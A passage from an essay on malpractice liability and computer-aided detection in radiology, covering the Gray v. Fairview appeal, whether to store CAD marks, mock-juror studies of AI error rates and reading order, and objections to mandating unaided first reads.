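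Gray's side appealed, and the Ohio Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp* (2004). It rejected the argument that the program's output was hearsay, because hearsay is an assertion by a person. It did not decide whether the output was reliable enough to be evidence. Gray's lawyers had not raised that objection at trial, so the judges considered only whether admitting the testimony was such a plain error that it made the trial unfair. They decided it was not, partly because the other evidence against D'Andrea was weak.

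Much of that weakness came from hindsight. One of Gray's experts admitted that she had noticed the calcifications only after seeing later mammograms with a tumour in the same area, and she could not say that D'Andrea had fallen below the standard of care. A defence expert had read the films in date order and noted nothing suspicious in those from 1998 before he learned of the cancer. Reviewers who audit withdrawn suspicions should also read the films in date order.

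Brenner, Ronald Wilt and Ulissey discussed the case in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in January 2006. Ridley reports their view that a negative CADe result can support a radiologist who did not recall a woman, without CADe becoming part of the standard of care. They also thought the courts had accepted the results as reliable supporting evidence, which goes further than the appeal judges did. (Wilt was defence counsel, so two of the three had an interest in how people read the case.)

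The "99%" in Ulissey's testimony is a negative predictive value, and it is misleading for the same reason as Transpara's. The jury had to decide whether a reasonable radiologist would have recalled Gray, and a missing mark is weak evidence on that question. In Ikeda and colleagues' study, the program failed to mark 71% of the subtle spots that none of the five radiologists had recalled and 41% of those that two had recalled. A missing mark was therefore only about 1.7 times as likely on a spot that nobody recalled as on one that two radiologists recalled.

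Gray accused D'Andrea of failing to act on calcifications that he had not reported as suspicious. The case therefore offers little reassurance to a radiologist who suspected a finding but dropped it when computer-aided detection did not mark it.

### Whether to keep the marks

Enforcing the unmarked-finding rule requires proof that the software did not mark the finding. In the early years, clinics often kept no record of the marks. AuntMinnie (2005) asked doctors and lawyers whether clinics should keep them. It reported that an engineer at R2 Technology, which made ImageChecker, believed more than 8 million sets of marks had been thrown away.

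Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had been an expert witness, favoured keeping the marks. He argued that a clinic that had discarded them might seem to be hiding something, and that a stored record might show that the program had missed the cancer too. Brenner also worried that a jury would hear that the radiologist had destroyed evidence. The radiologist Leonard Berlin and the lawyer Thomas Greeson replied that radiologists had no duty to keep the marks once they had signed the report. Greeson added that the same film could produce different marks each time a clinic scanned it. If only one printout in several marked a cancer, a radiologist might keep that one and be unable to prove later that the mark was a fluke.

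Greeson's point supports storing the marks for audits. If running the program again can give different marks, only a stored copy can show which marks the radiologist saw. Digital mammograms remove the variation from scanning film, but a clinic still needs the right image files and the same version of the program to repeat the analysis.

The American College of Radiology now recommends recording the software version, but it advises against storing AI output permanently unless the radiologist has incorporated it into her report. A clinic could meet that condition by having the report state whether the software agreed with her. The College suggests that practices consider doing this and notes that some states may require it.

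Radiologists may be wary of creating such records because patients' lawyers might obtain them. In Ohio, data about a patient's diagnosis or condition that a provider decides to keep is part of the medical record wherever the provider stores it, according to Court News Ohio's *Patient Medical Records Data Not Confined to What Is Kept*. Most states give some protection to reviews hospitals do to improve care, but that protection may not cover the original marks and log entries.

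### Experiments with mock jurors

Few malpractice cases reach a verdict, so Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues have studied the question with members of the public acting as jurors. In their 2025 experiment, which they published in *NEJM AI*, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the cases as hypothetical lawsuits. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

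| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Telling jurors that the AI had also missed the abnormality made no significant difference to their verdicts unless they also learned the AI's error rate. The 1% figure then helped the radiologist, at least in the brain-bleed case. But like Ulissey's 99%, it covers all the program's negative results, so it is the wrong figure to give jurors in a case where the radiologist dropped a suspicion.

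A second experiment varied when the radiologist saw the AI's result. All 282 participants read about a patient with a possible stroke whose CT scan showed a brain bleed. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and missed the bleed both times.

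*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the two readings. The second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment when no AI was used.

This gives radiologists a selfish reason to read first, which might work better than a warning in a manual. But the experiment changed both the order and the number of readings, so jurors may have been rewarding extra effort. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a radiologist who reads only once may appear to be passively deferring to the machine.

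The experiment also covers only cases in which the radiologist rejected the AI's flag. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI misses the abnormality. They might help a radiologist who recorded "normal" both times, but if she recorded "recall" first and "normal" after seeing no mark, the first reading would probably hurt her. Neither experiment included a radiologist who changed her mind. In both, jurors decided alone from short written summaries, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate together.

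### Objections to a mandate

A radiologist who fears that her first entry could be used in court can protect herself by leaving out borderline suspicions until she has seen the software's marks. She would then satisfy the lock, the log and the audit while depending on the software more than before. Harsher penalties for withdrawing a suspicion make this more tempting, which is a good reason to use audits for feedback rather than discipline, as far as the law allows.

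Other radiologists might respond by recalling more women. Baird argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI has become so risky that radiologists have an incentive not to do it, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. In the survey of 65 radiologists, 32.3% worried about their legal position when they overrode the software. If a rule also punished radiologists for dropping unmarked findings, they could be sued whether they followed the software or overrode it.

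Recording first opinions might raise recalls even without penalties. Radiologists in Helvie and colleagues' study recalled 31% more women than they did outside it. If recording caused all of that increase, an American practice that now recalls 83 women per 1,000 would recall about 109. The weak rule limits this problem because, unlike a mandate to work up everything a radiologist had ever suspected, it lets her withdraw a suspicion for a good reason.

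Many radiologists would probably tick the box without thinking if the workstation asked for a statement on every case. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had to tick a reminder to make their own assessment, and they still left patients untreated when the program withheld its prediction. A request for a reason only when a radiologist withdraws a suspicion is harder to answer automatically. It would come up about 45 times a year in the practice described above, which at a minute each is less than an hour. Most of the added time would come from the unaided first reading, which could take nearly a minute more per mammogram than concurrent use.

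Enforcement could also be unfair to radiologists. If a display shows "No Nodules/Masses Found" and radiologists overlook nodules, the design is partly at fault, but the law mostly holds the doctor responsible. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, notes that courts have seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that when nobody can explain a program's output, it is hard to establish what caused an error. A label that warns against relying on the absence of marks may protect the manufacturer, which can argue that the radiologist ignored the warning.

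A regulator could instead put the duty on manufacturers, since they can change the display. It could require them to offer a lock that hides the marks until the radiologist has read the images unaided, to export a log of when the marks appeared, or to test what happens to the cancers their software misses. Requiring every clinic to use the lock is harder to defend, because some products are cleared for concurrent use, and no trial in breast screening has compared that with reading the images unaided first.

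A clinic could set the marks to appear after the first assessment by default, which would be cheaper and easier to reverse than a legal mandate. Radiologists could override the setting, and the clinic would check the log to see how often they do. If most of them press the asterisk key to override it within seconds, the clinic has learned that the default isn't working or that its radiologists don't think the extra time is worth it. But a default can't protect a radiologist whose employer expects her to read faster than an unaided first reading allows, whereas a legal mandate could, because it would apply to the employer too.
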